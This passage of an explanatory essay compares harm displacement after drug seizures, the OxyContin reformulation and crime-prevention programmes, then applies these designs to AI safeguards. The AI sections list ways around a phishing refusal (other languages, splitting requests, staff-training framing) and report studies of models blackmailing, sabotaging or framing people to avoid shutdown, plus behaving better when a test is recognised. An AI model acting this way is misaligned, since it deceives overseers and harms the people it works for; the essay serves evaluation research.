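Overdose deaths would cluster around drug seizures even if the seizures had no effect, because police go where people sell drugs, which is also where people overdose. Police may also go when a market is becoming more dangerous, perhaps because a stronger batch has arrived. San Francisco's crackdown was a response to record overdose deaths.

The Indianapolis design accounts well for where seizures happen. Because the shuffling changes only the dates, a street corner that is always dangerous looks just as dangerous in the shuffled data. The design accounts less well for timing. Ray and colleagues subtracted the overdoses before each seizure from those after it, and found that deaths rose after opioid seizures by more than chance would explain, which counts against the idea that police were simply reacting to a run of deaths. But a strong new batch of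 drugs could lead to a seizure on Monday and deaths on Thursday without the seizure causing the deaths. Ray and colleagues say that their method cannot establish causation.

Kral and colleagues also made sure the seizure came first, and their one-day window leaves less time for other things to change. But their control for place is weaker. They used an index of deprivation, which is a crude substitute for knowing where the open-air drug markets are, and most of the deaths were in and around the Tenderloin, a neighbourhood with such markets.

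In San Francisco, the risk was highest on the first day. One might expect it to build over several days, because tolerance takes time to fall and customers do not run out of drugs the moment police arrest their seller. The timing fits a quick switch to an unfamiliar seller better than lost tolerance, but it also fits a dangerous batch that was already on the street.

Other studies mostly point the same way, but many have the same weakness. *A scoping review of law enforcement drug seizures and overdose mortality* (2024) found 14 US studies, of which 86 percent reported at least one statistically significant positive association. A study that tests many combinations of drug, distance and time can easily find at least one. A positive association could also arise if seizures merely reflect supply, because a county with more fentanyl will have more seizures and more deaths even if the seizures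 don't affect the deaths. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has endorsed using seizures as a measure of supply, as Zibbell, Aldridge and colleagues (2019) point out in *Association of Law Enforcement Seizures of Heroin, Fentanyl, and Carfentanil*.

A more convincing study would use seizures whose timing was unrelated to the local market, for example because a court backlog decided when officers could carry out a warrant. It would also run longer. Supporters hope that enforcement will eventually raise prices and reduce drug use, which neither city's data could show within three weeks and 500 metres.

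Health services can act on the pattern before anyone establishes whether seizures cause overdoses or are only a sign of danger. Ray and colleagues suggest that police promptly tell overdose-prevention agencies about seizures so that outreach workers can go to the area.

### The reformulation of OxyContin

In 2010 Purdue Pharma changed the supply of OxyContin nationwide within days, for reasons unrelated to local conditions. OxyContin, a prescription painkiller that Purdue introduced in 1996, releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, but people could crush the original pill and snort or inject the full dose at once. On 5 August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping that version, and four days later it began shipping one that turned gummy when crushed. The new pill was a safeguard in much the same sense as a chatbot's refusals, and people blocked by either could turn to another supplier.

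Because the pill changed everywhere at once, there was no unaffected state to serve as a control. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, reasoned that the change should matter more where more people had been misusing OxyContin. A federal household survey gave them each state's rate of misuse for 2004 to 2009, which ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. They then estimated this equation:

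$$Y_{st} = \alpha_s + \gamma_t + \delta_t \times \text{Misuse}_s + \varepsilon_{st}$$

Here $Y_{st}$ is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state $s$ and year $t$. $\alpha_s$ accounts for lasting differences between states, $\gamma_t$ accounts for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{st}$ is the unexplained remainder. The term $\delta_t$ measures how much more heroin deaths had changed since 2009 in states where earlier misuse was higher. If the new pill led people to switch to heroin, $\delta_t$ should be near zero before the pill's introduction and positive after it.

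Tamper-resistant OxyContin reduced misuse of the drug, as its makers intended. Misuse fell by about 40 percent nationally between 2010 and 2014, and by nearly half in the states where it had been most common. For each additional percentage point of earlier misuse in a state, the rate fell by a further 0.8 points from its 2008–2009 level, but by only 0.4 points from its level in the two survey rounds before that.

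Heroin deaths, by contrast, had almost no relationship with OxyContin misuse before 2010, but from 2011 they rose fastest in the states where misuse had been highest. Each percentage point of earlier misuse added about 2.5 heroin deaths per 100,000 people by 2013. The model therefore implies that heroin deaths per 100,000 people rose by about 2.2 more in Rhode Island than in Illinois.

Alpert and colleagues tested several other explanations. The result held when they left out Florida, which was closing its "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids freely. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, and deaths from cocaine showed no similar pattern.

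Their finding on total deaths is less certain. They conclude that the new pill shifted deaths from one drug to another without reducing the total. But their estimates for all overdoses are imprecise, partly because prescription-opioid deaths had already been growing faster in the high-misuse states. The data show no net benefit in the first three years, though a modest fall or rise in deaths remains possible.

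Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method, searching monthly data for when each trend changed. Oxycodone consumption stopped rising in August 2010, the month of the switch to the reformulated pills, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks turned downwards at that time, so a general crackdown on painkillers is an unlikely cause.

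Evans and colleagues also compared states, but used earlier oxycodone consumption and earlier heroin deaths instead of OxyContin misuse. They treated the earlier heroin deaths as a sign of how easily people could buy heroin. Heroin deaths accelerated most where both measures had been high. Deaths from heroin and other opioids combined did not fall, and the researchers estimate that one heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented.

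### Disputes about the size of the effect

There is more dispute about how much of the heroin epidemic the reformulation caused. Heroin deaths per head doubled between 2010 and 2013, and Alpert and colleagues attribute up to 80 percent of the increase to the reformulation. They reached that figure by predicting what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse. No such state existed, so they had to extrapolate beyond their data.

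Some researchers think the switch to heroin was already under way before the new pill. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the evidence on whether policy caused the switch as limited and mixed, and cites research that dates the switch to before 2010. Alpert and colleagues acknowledge that heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007. An earlier start is a good reason to doubt that the new pill began the epidemic, but it does not explain why states diverged so sharply afterwards, or why the divergence was in line with their earlier OxyContin misuse.

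*Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) tracked shipments of Opana ER, a similar slow-release opioid that people could still crush. By January 2012, increased use of Opana ER had offset about 41 percent of the decline in OxyContin use. The share ranged from nearly all of the decline in Tennessee and West Virginia to about 3 percent in Maine.

In February 2012 the maker of Opana ER also introduced a crush-resistant version, and more people switched to heroin in states where Opana ER use had been high. Graham and colleagues estimate that without this second shift, heroin deaths would have grown by up to 33 percent less between 2009 and 2016. Their work lowers the share of deaths attributable to OxyContin's reformulation alone, but it strengthens the evidence that people switch to heroin when pills become harder to crush, since a similar shift followed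 both reformulations.

The long-term effect is also uncertain. Alpert and colleagues note that a pill that is harder to abuse might prevent new addictions, a benefit that would take years to appear. But the later studies that Graham and colleagues review link the reformulation to more deaths from synthetic opioids once fentanyl entered the heroin supply, and eventually to large increases in opioid deaths overall. These studies also found more injecting and more blood-borne disease, which a count of overdoses would not include.

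### Falling deaths and the Department of Homeland Security

Overdose deaths have since fallen. GAO's *Illicit Fentanyl* (2025) cites a CDC estimate that synthetic opioids killed about 48,000 people in 2024, about 36 percent fewer than the provisional figure for 2023. Fentanyl seizures led by DHS also fell, from about 38,700 pounds in fiscal 2023 to 29,200 in fiscal 2024. Judged by weight seized, the department did worse during a period when deaths fell sharply.

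The totals don't show whether enforcement caused the fall. DHS officials told GAO that they could not isolate their own contribution, because drug education or wider access to medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, mainly naloxone, might also explain an improvement. A smaller or weaker supply of fentanyl could also explain the fall, and enforcement may or may not have caused that change in supply.

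Researchers can partly tell these explanations apart. Naloxone should lower the share of overdoses that are fatal without changing how many people overdose, whereas a weaker drug supply should reduce both fatal and non-fatal overdoses. But people who revive a friend with naloxone often do not call an ambulance, so official counts of non-fatal overdoses may fall even if no fewer people overdose. Education should reduce the number of people who use drugs, but this is hard to check once a government stops its drug-use surveys.

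GAO found that DHS was poorly equipped to answer this question. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023 required the department to set up a programme to collect data and measure how well its efforts against fentanyl trafficking work, but it had not done so by April 2025. DHS had given the job to CBP, which had no access to data from Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the department's other main agency for fentanyl cases.

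DHS published four output metrics: the weight of fentanyl seized, the number of drug-making devices seized, the value of cash HSI confiscated, and the value of property it confiscated. The department's statistics office planned to add other outputs: arrests, indictments, convictions and seizures of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. DHS officials told GAO that more seizures could mean either better enforcement or more fentanyl. They considered overdose deaths, street prices and the break-up of trafficking organisations more informative, and CBP monitors deaths and prices internally.

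Fentanyl seizures by Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) fell by 39 percent in fiscal 2025, according to an inspector general's audit reported by CNN. The fall probably did not mean that fentanyl had become scarce, because the Drug Enforcement Administration announced several record seizures in the same year. The audit found that HSI had moved agents to immigration work, which reduced one drug team from seven people to two or three.

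DHS has also claimed success from figures that moved in opposite directions. The Washington Examiner's *DHS touts Trump administration’s border security efforts with increase in drug seizures* reports that the department presented increased drug seizures as a success and also cited a 56 percent drop in fentanyl trafficking. CBP officials had told GAO that nobody can estimate total illicit production, because people can make fentanyl in a basement and store it indefinitely. The trafficking figure is therefore probably based on seizures. If so, DHS counted both a rise in overall drug seizures and a fall in fentanyl seizures as successes.

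DHS agreed to GAO's three recommendations: to create the programme that the law requires, to give whoever runs it access to data from across the department, and to set performance goals for its work on fentanyl. All three were still open after the department's update in June 2026. By then DHS had chosen its Office of Homeland Security Statistics to run the programme, although officials from that office had said during GAO's review that setting it up was not their responsibility. DHS expected to establish the programme by the end of September and to finish the goals by the end of December.

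Another House bill, the *Measuring Illicit Fentanyl Trafficking Act* (2026), would direct DHS to develop performance metrics for the "detection, deterrence, and seizure of fentanyl", a description that does not mention deaths. Members introduced the bill in April 2026, and the Homeland Security Committee sent an amended version to the full House in July.

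## How can displacement be measured?

The new OxyContin pill reached every US state at once, so researchers could not compare states that had it with states that did not. Most crime-prevention programmes start in a few places, so an evaluator can compare those places with others that did not get the programme. But the result will be wrong if the programme pushes harm into the comparison places or protects them too.

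### Interference

Statisticians call this problem interference: treating one unit, such as a street or a person, changes the outcome for another.

Suppose a city has 200 similar streets with ten burglaries each a year, and police add patrols to 100 of them. Burglaries on the patrolled streets fall to eight each, but half of the burglaries that no longer happen there move to the other 100 streets, which now have 11 each. An evaluator who compares the two groups will find three fewer burglaries per patrolled street and credit the patrols with preventing 300, although the city has only 100 fewer. Comparing the patrolled streets before and after gives 200, which is also too high but closer to the truth. Comparing the two groups is less accurate because it counts each burglary that moves twice, first as a fall on a patrolled street and then as a rise on a street used as the benchmark.

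Under diffusion of benefits, the comparison instead underestimates the reduction in burglaries. If the patrols also scare burglars off the other streets, so that burglaries there fall to nine per street, the comparison shows a difference of only one per street, or 100 in total, although the city has 300 fewer burglaries.

Let $d$ be the change that the programme causes on each treated street and $s$ the change that it causes on each untreated one. With equal numbers of both,

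$$\text{estimated effect} = d - s \qquad \text{net effect} = d + s$$

The programme looks better than it is when displacement makes $s$ positive, and worse when diffusion makes $s$ negative. If every prevented burglary moved to an untreated street, the comparison would show twice the true fall on the patrolled streets, even though the city as a whole had no fewer burglaries.

The usual remedy is to divide untreated places into those near enough for harm to move there and those probably too far away.

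### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a ratio for measuring displacement. Calculating it requires counts of crime before and after the programme in a target area A, a nearby area B and a control area C.

The control area shows what would have happened anyway. If crime in C went from $C_0$ to $C_1$, one would expect crime in A to grow or shrink in the same proportion, from $A_0$ to $A_0 \times C_1/C_0$. The programme's effect in A is the gap between the actual count and this expected one, and the same goes for B. The quotient divides the second gap by the first:

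$$\text{WDQ} = \frac{B_1 - B_0\,\dfrac{C_1}{C_0}}{A_1 - A_0\,\dfrac{C_1}{C_0}} = \frac{\dfrac{B_1}{C_1} - \dfrac{B_0}{C_0}}{\dfrac{A_1}{C_1} - \dfrac{A_0}{C_0}}$$

Bowers and Johnson use the form on the right, which comes from dividing the top and bottom by $C_1$. In the example below, crime in the control area rises by a quarter.

| Area | Before | After | Expected without the programme | Effect |
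|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 100 | 75 | 125 | −50 |
| B (nearby) | 80 | 125 | 100 | +25 |
| C (control) | 400 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The quotient is 25 divided by −50, or −0.5, which means that half of the gain in A reappeared as harm in B. The programme still prevented 25 crimes overall, because A and B together had 200 crimes and would have had 225 without it. Someone who looked only at the raw counts might conclude that the programme had backfired, because crime in the two areas rose from 180 to 200.

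A quotient above 0 indicates diffusion of benefits, and one above 1 means the nearby area gained more than the target. Between −1 and 0, some harm moved, but the programme still did more good than harm. At −1, the nearby area's loss cancels out the target's gain, and below −1 the loss is larger than the gain.

These readings hold only if the target area improved relative to the control. If crime gets worse in both A and B, the numerator and denominator are both positive, so the quotient is positive too, just as it would be if benefits had spread. An evaluator should therefore check the denominator first. If it is close to zero, even a trivial change in B produces a very large quotient.

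The quotient is also affected by chance. If crimes occur independently, a count of 125 will typically vary by about 11, its square root. A change of that size in B's final count would put the quotient in the example between about −0.3 and −0.7, and the other five counts vary as well. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, calls the results descriptive and notes that Bowers and Johnson meant the quotient to show whether displacement may have occurred, not its absolute size.

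Interference can still occur if crime moves into the control area, C. Suppose that ten of the 100 additional crimes in C had moved there from A. The underlying growth would then be 22.5 percent rather than 25 percent, and the same calculation would give 47.5 fewer crimes in A, 27 more in B and ten more in C. The true net reduction would be 10.5 crimes, less than half of the 25 that the evaluator reported.

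The evaluator must also choose the boundary of B. If B is too small, it misses crime that moved further away, and if it is too large, a real increase is hard to detect among thousands of unrelated crimes. Cahill dealt with this by drawing two rings around each of five public housing sites under redevelopment, one extending 1,000 feet from the site and the other from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. The quotients consistently indicated diffusion of benefits in Washington, D.C., but were mixed in Milwaukee, where some indicated displacement. Washington's housing authority had rehoused tenants all over the city. Neither ring could detect any crime that moved with them, and Cahill had no data on where the tenants went.

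### How often crime moves

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reported similar rates of displacement and diffusion across 574 checks in 102 evaluations. Where crime did move, the amount was on average smaller than the programme's gains. Only 13 of the evaluations had the data for a more exact analysis using the weighted displacement quotient, which gave similar results.

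The 574 checks are weaker evidence than they may appear. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each one was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a lenient standard. The checks are also not independent, because each evaluation contributed more than five on average. The 102 evaluations came from a collection of more than 200, so about half the collection contributed no evidence either way.

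Later reviews concentrate on hot-spot policing, in which officers spend more time at the few small places with the most crime. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, found 65 studies containing 78 tests. In the 40 tests that measured displacement or diffusion, crime also fell slightly, on average, in the surrounding areas. Telep, Weisburd and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, found that displacement was also uncommon when programmes covered larger areas.

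Results vary widely between studies. Researchers in Jersey City designed a study to look for displacement after police cracked down on a prostitution site and a drug market. Crime fell by 45 percent at the prostitution site and 58 percent at the drug market, and it also fell in the surrounding blocks. Fieldwork and interviews with arrested offenders confirmed that they had not simply moved nearby. In Philadelphia, foot patrols reduced violent street crime by 23 percent. Some of it moved nearby, but less than the patrols had prevented. In Newark, overall violence fell in the blocks around the target area, but robbery rose in those blocks.

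Most evaluations are less suited to measuring displacement than the one in Jersey City. In *Measuring immediate spatial displacement*, Weisburd and Green (1995) argue that conventional studies are weak at detecting displacement, partly because researchers design them to detect the main effect. If a hot spot that had 100 crimes now has 20 fewer, the fall is easy to see. If those 20 crimes spread over surrounding blocks that had 1,000, crime there rises by only 2 percent, which is less than the usual year-to-year variation. Researchers would report a clear benefit and "no significant displacement" even though all 20 crimes had moved.

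*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) makes a related criticism of an earlier hot-spot review. Eight of the review's 13 estimates of nearby effects had p-values below 0.001, which means chance alone would almost never produce them. Yet the typical study treated fewer than 30 places, too few for that much precision. If the studies overstated their precision, the review's average is also less precise than it appeared, and the range of plausible effects probably includes both large displacement and large diffusion.

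### The Bogotá experiment

Blattman and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale. In 2016 a new mayor of Bogotá wanted to concentrate police and city services on the streets with the most crime. The researchers and the police selected 1,919 streets, counting each stretch between two intersections as one street, and the researchers randomly assigned them to extra patrols, city services, both or neither. For eight months, 756 streets received nearly double the usual patrol time, an extra 77 minutes a day. The city assigned 201 streets to better lighting and rubbish clearance, and 75 of these also got the patrols. Police records covered all 136,984 streets in the city, so the researchers could look for displacement almost anywhere.

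The researchers did not know how far crime would move, so before the experiment they divided untreated streets into three bands by distance from the nearest treated street: less than 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and more than 500 metres. They also wrote down in advance a rule for merging bands that showed no difference. Based on the data, they classified untreated streets within 250 metres as exposed and the rest as controls.

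| Streets | Change in reported crimes per street | Number of streets | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra patrols | −0.098 | 756 | −74 |
| Better services | −0.133 | 201 | −27 |
| Within 250 m of extra patrols | +0.017 | 52,095 | +872 |
| Within 250 m of better services | +0.002 | 21,286 | +42 |
| Net change | | | +813 |

An increase of 0.017 crimes is too small to notice on one street, but there are so many nearby streets that the total increase exceeds the reduction on the treated streets. However, none of the four effects is statistically significant, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the net change runs from 914 fewer crimes to 1,926 more.

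The estimate is also hard to take literally. It implies about nine additional crimes nearby for each one the programme prevented, far more than relocation alone could produce. Either much of the nearby increase is noise or the programme prevented more crime on the treated streets than estimated. A firmer finding comes from the published version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), which rules out a reduction in total crime of more than 2 percent.

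Property crime and violent crime appeared to respond differently to the patrols. Across treated and nearby streets, the best estimate is that property crimes rose by 990 and violent crimes fell by 177, including 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults, or about 5 percent of the city's total for those two crimes. Neither change is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is significant at the 10 percent level. Blattman and colleagues suggest that the offender's motive explains the difference. A thief who avoids a patrolled street still wants money and can steal around the corner. Most homicides in Bogotá arise from fights, and someone kept out of a fight by a patrol probably won't go looking for another.

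Other cases fit this explanation. Blattman and colleagues cite research showing that Mexican drug traffickers moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and that drunk drivers in India took other routes to avoid checkpoints. Braga, Turchan and colleagues report that the Indian programme reduced night-time road deaths by 25 percent despite these detours.

The Bogotá study also shows how a careless analysis can exaggerate displacement. A street in the crowded centre will be near a treated street in almost any random draw, and it is also likely to have more crime for other reasons. In a simple comparison, that extra crime would look like an effect of the patrols. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each street based on its chance of ending up in its group, and they simulated the random assignment thousands of times to see how large an effect chance alone could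 produce. Without these corrections, the estimated displacement was much larger and highly significant.

Police records contain only about a fifth of Bogotá's crimes, and people might report more of them when they see more officers. The researchers surveyed about 24,000 residents and found no sign that the programme had made them more willing to report crime. But the study could not detect crime that moved more than 500 metres, for example to a street with richer victims and fewer police.

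### Two-stage randomisation

Bogotá treated only a small share of its streets. If it had treated most of them, thieves would have had fewer places to go, and displacement might have been quite different. An evaluator can measure how displacement changes with the share of streets treated by randomising twice. First, they randomly assign each neighbourhood a share of streets to treat, with some neighbourhoods assigned zero. Then they randomly pick which streets to treat in each of the other neighbourhoods.

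In this invented example, every neighbourhood has 100 streets.

| Share of streets with patrols | Burglaries per patrolled street | Burglaries per other street | Total in the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 6 | 10.5 | 960 |
| 80% | 8 | 14 | 920 |

Neighbourhoods with no patrols show what burglary would have been like without the programme. Streets without patrols in the other neighbourhoods show how much harm moved: an additional 0.5 burglaries per street when police patrol 20 percent of streets, and four when they patrol 80 percent. For a treated share $\pi$, the net effect per street is

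$$\pi\,\bar{Y}_{\text{treated}}(\pi) + (1-\pi)\,\bar{Y}_{\text{untreated}}(\pi) - \bar{Y}(0)$$

where each $\bar{Y}$ is an average number of burglaries per street.

The neighbourhood totals show that each patrolled street prevents two burglaries when few streets have patrols, but only one when most do. Comparing patrolled streets with others in the same neighbourhood would wrongly suggest that patrols work better on a large scale, because the gap between them grows from 4.5 burglaries to 6.

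The Bogotá researchers also randomised in two stages, but they did so to spread out the treated streets. They first chose police beats and then no more than two streets in each, which left more of the untreated streets far enough away to serve as controls. They did not deliberately vary the share of treated streets, so their results cannot show how displacement changes with scale.

Two-stage randomisation is expensive because how much an evaluator can learn about net effects depends on the number of neighbourhoods rather than the number of streets. A trial in ten neighbourhoods with 100 streets each has a sample of ten for estimating net effects. The neighbourhoods must also be far enough apart that harm doesn't cross from one to another.

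### Applying the design to AI safeguards

A safeguard can change what an AI model does, what people do, or both. The model's behaviour is easier to measure. A developer can copy a model, add safety training to one copy, and give both copies the same tests. Any difference beyond random variation in the answers comes from the training. Researchers studying the effect of patrols on a city can't make the same comparison, because they can't copy the city and leave one copy without patrols.

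The tests should still cover more than the behaviour that the training targets. For the phishing safeguard, the three areas might become three sets of tests:

| Set | Invented examples | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Plain requests in English for a phishing e-mail | The safeguard works where developers aimed it |
| Nearby | The same request in Swahili, split over several messages, or presented as a staff-training exercise; scripts for phone scams | Harm moved, or the benefit spread |
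| Comparison | Harmful requests unrelated to fraud, scored by the same graders | Something else changed, such as the strictness of the grading |

The safeguard must not affect results on the comparison set, but it might, because training a model to refuse one kind of request may make it more cautious about others. If the two copies score differently on the comparison set, the set is not a valid control. The weighted displacement quotient is also unreliable when a model almost never fails the comparison tests, because it divides by the failure rate on those tests, so differences in percentage points are safer.

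Test scores alone cannot show how people respond to a safety measure. Suppose that each month people send a model 1,000 plain phishing requests and 100 split into harmless-looking parts. The model complies with 80 percent of the plain requests and 60 percent of the split ones. Training reduces compliance with plain requests to 30 percent but leaves compliance with split requests at 60 percent. People respond by splitting 500 of the requests they would have sent whole.

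| | Plain requests | Successful | Split requests | Successful | Total successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 800 | 100 | 60 | 860 |
| After | 500 | 150 | 600 | 360 | 510 |

The safeguard prevents 350 phishing messages a month, but it appears to prevent 650 when judged by the target figures alone, because 300 of those have moved. The score on the nearby test stays at 60 percent, so it doesn't reveal the move. To detect it, the evaluator also has to count how many requests of each kind people send.

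The nearby set is most credible if the evaluator chooses it before the safeguard launches, since afterwards it is easy to pick whichever tests support a preferred conclusion. The evaluator can start by asking what the user wants and how else they could get it. Criminologists' six kinds of displacement can serve as a checklist, starting with the alternatives that take the least effort. If the company first tries the safeguard on a small group, the evaluator can see from its logs what refused users attempt next. The Bogotá results suggest paying most attention to people with a lasting motive, such as fraudsters, who are probably more likely to try again than someone who wants to send an abusive message in a moment of anger.

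The evaluator should then write down the three sets, run all of them before the launch, and withhold the nearby tests from the model's developers. If developers train on those tests, the tests become part of the target and the evaluator needs new ones. The plan should also say what will count as displacement. Blattman and colleagues later regretted part of their rule, which would have let them ignore nearby effects that narrowly missed statistical significance, even if those effects were large enough to cancel the programme's gains.

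Held-out tests of AI models, which use material that developers kept out of training, already provide something like a nearby set. To measure displacement, a published evaluation would also have to report results on that set from before the safeguard was added, show that the tests were chosen in advance, and include a comparison that the safeguard could not affect.

Measuring where people go requires something closer to two-stage randomisation. A company could introduce an additional safeguard gradually, covering no accounts in some organisations or countries, half in others and all in the rest. If misuse rose among the uncovered accounts in the half-covered groups, that would suggest that people were switching accounts or asking others to send their requests. Randomising individual accounts would miss this, because one person can hold several. Even two-stage randomisation would only detect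 movement within the company's own service, so it couldn't distinguish users who left for a competitor from those who gave up.

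## Does safety training change an AI model's behaviour or only its test results?

Developers can train a model to do well on a safety test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported a clear example in May 2026, but it also found a kind of training whose benefits extended to situations it did not cover. A month later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported wider gains. Both companies were testing their own models, so independent replication would be valuable. Studies of models that use tools or work in languages other than English are less encouraging, although most of them cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

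### Held-out tests

A held-out test is kept out of training and differs enough from the training material to show whether an improvement carries over. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 requests for phishing e-mails, trains a model to refuse 900 of them and tests it on the other 100. Although the model has never seen those 100, a good score shows only that it refuses more requests for phishing e-mails. Testing it on requests for phone-scam scripts would reveal more about whether it had become less willing to help with fraud.

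### Training a model not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, a model that handles a company's e-mail reads messages showing that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or blackmail him.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix this. Its main measure is how often the model misbehaves, averaged across three kinds of dilemma in which it can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The paper calls these tests honeypots because each offers the model an unethical way to reach a goal it has been given. The models used had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have read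 about it.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs. The researchers first tried training it on dilemmas much like those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of these dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on those transcripts lowered the rate only to 15 percent.

The researchers then gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its example answers, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The model made the same choices as in the first set, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation than simply to ignore the temptation. Training on these answers reduced misconduct to about 3 percent.

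The third kind of material consisted of conversations in which the user has the dilemma and the model, which has no tools, only gives advice. For example, the user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. The table gives the size of each training set in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training material | Size | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
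| None of these | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations matched the best result from training on the dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth of the material. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good conduct than from examples of it. That is plausible, but the experiments do not separate the effect of reasons from that of everything else that makes an answer good. Claude reviewed each advice conversation against the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why, and rewrote the reply. Without this step, the misconduct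 rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no additional training. The unrevised replies also gave advice about ethical dilemmas, and presumably included reasons, so the quality of the reasoning seems to matter a great deal.

Other material that did not resemble the test also helped. In a separate experiment, training on both documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

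### Did the misconduct move?

Anthropic also ran an automated audit that tested the models in a much broader range of situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the original test did not reduce misconduct in the audit. The model trained on advice did better than the models trained on either set of dilemmas, even though its training set was much smaller.

A released model showed a similar pattern. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic dilemmas, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from the training dilemmas, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods. This comparison is weaker because the two models differ in many other ways.

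The misconduct in the audit is best described as harm that the training left unchanged. Displacement would mean that training against blackmail caused more misconduct elsewhere, and Kutasov and colleagues report only that there was no improvement. There is also little reason to expect an increase, because a model that doesn't blackmail someone in one conversation has no unmet need to carry into the next, whereas a thief who avoids a patrolled street still needs money.

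Displacement is easier to imagine within a single task, where a model that still acts to avoid shutdown might stop using blackmail and try another forbidden method. A test that counts only blackmail would miss this, so an evaluator should record every kind of misconduct the scenario allows.

Kutasov and colleagues also attribute the original problem to a gap in what the safety training covered. Anthropic trained Claude 4 on safety material that consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting, such as managing a company's e-mail, the model fell back on what it had learned from the internet and fiction about how AIs behave. In one of the dilemmas, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the remedy is broader training.

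Even if training on the test doesn't shift harm elsewhere, it makes the remaining harm harder to detect. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such methods "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general." Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of difficult situations of every kind, and its developer tests only one kind. Before training, the test shows a rate of about 20 percent, so the developer knows there is a problem. After training on cases similar to those in the test, the test shows 3 percent, but the rate in all the other situations is still 20 percent. Users in those situations are no worse off, but the developer may now release the model or give it more authority.

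This resembles concealment, although nobody has hidden anything. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one trick for getting round a model's refusals. But they saw blackmail as a symptom of a wider problem, and a test for a symptom is useful only while changes in the symptom reflect changes in the problem.

### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

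Training can change a model's behaviour in situations well outside the training material. Earlier researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could also make it act deceptively or give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way.

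The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and created conversations that tested them in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. They then gave two versions of a model the same amount of training. One version trained only on OpenAI's standard material. For the other, they replaced 5 percent of that material with the new conversations.

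The average score on new conversations of the same type rose from 0.41 to 0.61, so the training worked on the kind of conversation it targeted. To find out whether the improvement carried over, the researchers used 53 tests that other teams, inside and outside OpenAI, had built independently. The model with trait training did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and scores declined significantly on three tests.

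Jagadeesh and colleagues do not name the three measures, which is a serious omission for anyone looking for displaced harm. If all three measured, for example, how a model treats people who are absent from the conversation, harm might have shifted onto those people. Such a shift is less likely if the measures have nothing in common.

Evaluation awareness could account for part of the gains, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the model with trait training did better on 14 of these. Its average gain on the 16 was 3.6 points, well below the average for all 53. The tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the lower figure does not prove that the other gains are inflated, but it is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

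More frequent refusals could also raise a model's safety score. On a set of alignment tests, the model with trait training refused 23.9 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the other version. The researchers therefore compared the two versions on questions that both had answered. On those questions, the trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

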